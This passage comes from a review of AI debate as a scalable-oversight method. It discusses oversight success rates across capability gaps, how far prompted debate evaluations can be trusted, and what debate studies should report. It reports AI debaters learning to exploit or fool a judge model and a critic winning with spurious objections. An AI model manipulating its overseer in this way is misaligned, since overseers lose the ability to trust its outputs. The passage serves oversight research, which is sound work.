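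*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) makes the broader criticism that alignment safety cases tend to justify a system after it has been developed, whereas safety-critical industries use them to reduce hazards throughout a system's life. For debate, following the industry practice would mean retesting the judge whenever the debaters change.

### Wider gaps in ability

The claim about stronger AI also requires debate to keep working as the gap in ability between the debaters and the judge grows. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) studied this with models of different abilities, measured by their ratings on Chatbot Arena, where users vote on chatbots' answers. The study used 20 questions from each of four datasets. The debaters' ability made little difference on any of them. More capable judges did better on three, but the judge's ability also made little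 difference on the fourth, BoolQ. More capable debaters therefore didn't fool the judge more often, but they didn't make it more accurate either, unlike in the study by Khan and colleagues.

Engels and colleagues then estimated how often oversight would succeed if the overseen system were 400 rating points ahead of the overseer. The oversight could proceed in steps, with each model that passes becoming the overseer of a stronger one. They estimated a success rate of 51.7% for debate and between 9.4% and 13.5% for three other games, such as finding a backdoor in code. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* correctly cites debate's rate as the highest of the four, but Engels and colleagues acknowledge that a judge who flips a coin is right in half of all debates, whereas guessing almost never wins the other games.

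An accuracy of 51.7% would mean that debate offers almost no protection at that gap, but the estimate extends straight lines well beyond the data, since the strongest and weakest models in the study were only 274 points apart. The study also used few questions and untrained debaters, so the estimate isn't a strong reason to give up on debate. Hidden-passage experiments can't show whether debate would work at that gap, because they replace the capability gap with an information gap.

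### How much the current results count

The best reason to take prompted evaluations seriously is that one of their predictions has held up. In 2024, Khan and colleagues found that judges were more accurate when best-of-N selection and better models made the debaters more persuasive. Later that year, Arnesen and colleagues trained debaters to win, and judge accuracy rose again. Evaluations are also much cheaper than training, and they can expose a judge's weaknesses before anyone rewards a model for exploiting them.

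There are also strong reasons for caution. The Google DeepMind researchers, whose training results are among the most encouraging so far, think debaters will learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. They contrast their results with a study by Wells and colleagues on easier problems, in which solutions became more accurate but the critic learned to win with spurious objections. They also used the correct answers to reward a critic for convincing the judge of the truth, but the critic improved slowly. If true claims were naturally much more persuasive to this judge, the critic should have learned faster.

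A judge that prompted debaters can fool would probably be fooled by trained ones too. A high score against prompted debaters is much weaker evidence that debate would work in training, because those debaters put only mild pressure on the judge. However, a low score may just mean that the debaters argued badly, as GPT-4 did in 2023.

### What a debate study should report

Some of these problems are easy to reduce with better reporting. Yang and colleagues propose a minimum record for any study with model judges, including raw outputs, unreadable verdicts and results with the answers in reverse order. Debate studies should also do the following:

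- Publish the prompts they rejected as well as the final ones, and say which choices relied on the answer key. The accuracy figure should come from questions that played no part in those choices.
- Try at least two judge prompts on at least two judge models, using the same transcripts. Include the baselines, because a prompt can affect them more than it affects debate.
- Give the number of questions as well as the number of verdicts, and say how many verdicts changed in each direction between conditions.
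- Report wrong approvals and wrong rejections separately, and give the concession rate for each side.
- List the datasets they dropped. Elasky and colleagues abandoned BigCodeBench, APPS and OMNI-Math because of poor answer labels, and found several other datasets too easy for their models.
- Measure accuracy at several levels of pressure to win, such as 1, 4 and 16 drafts or successive stages of training, and include a judge that had no part in selecting or training the debaters.
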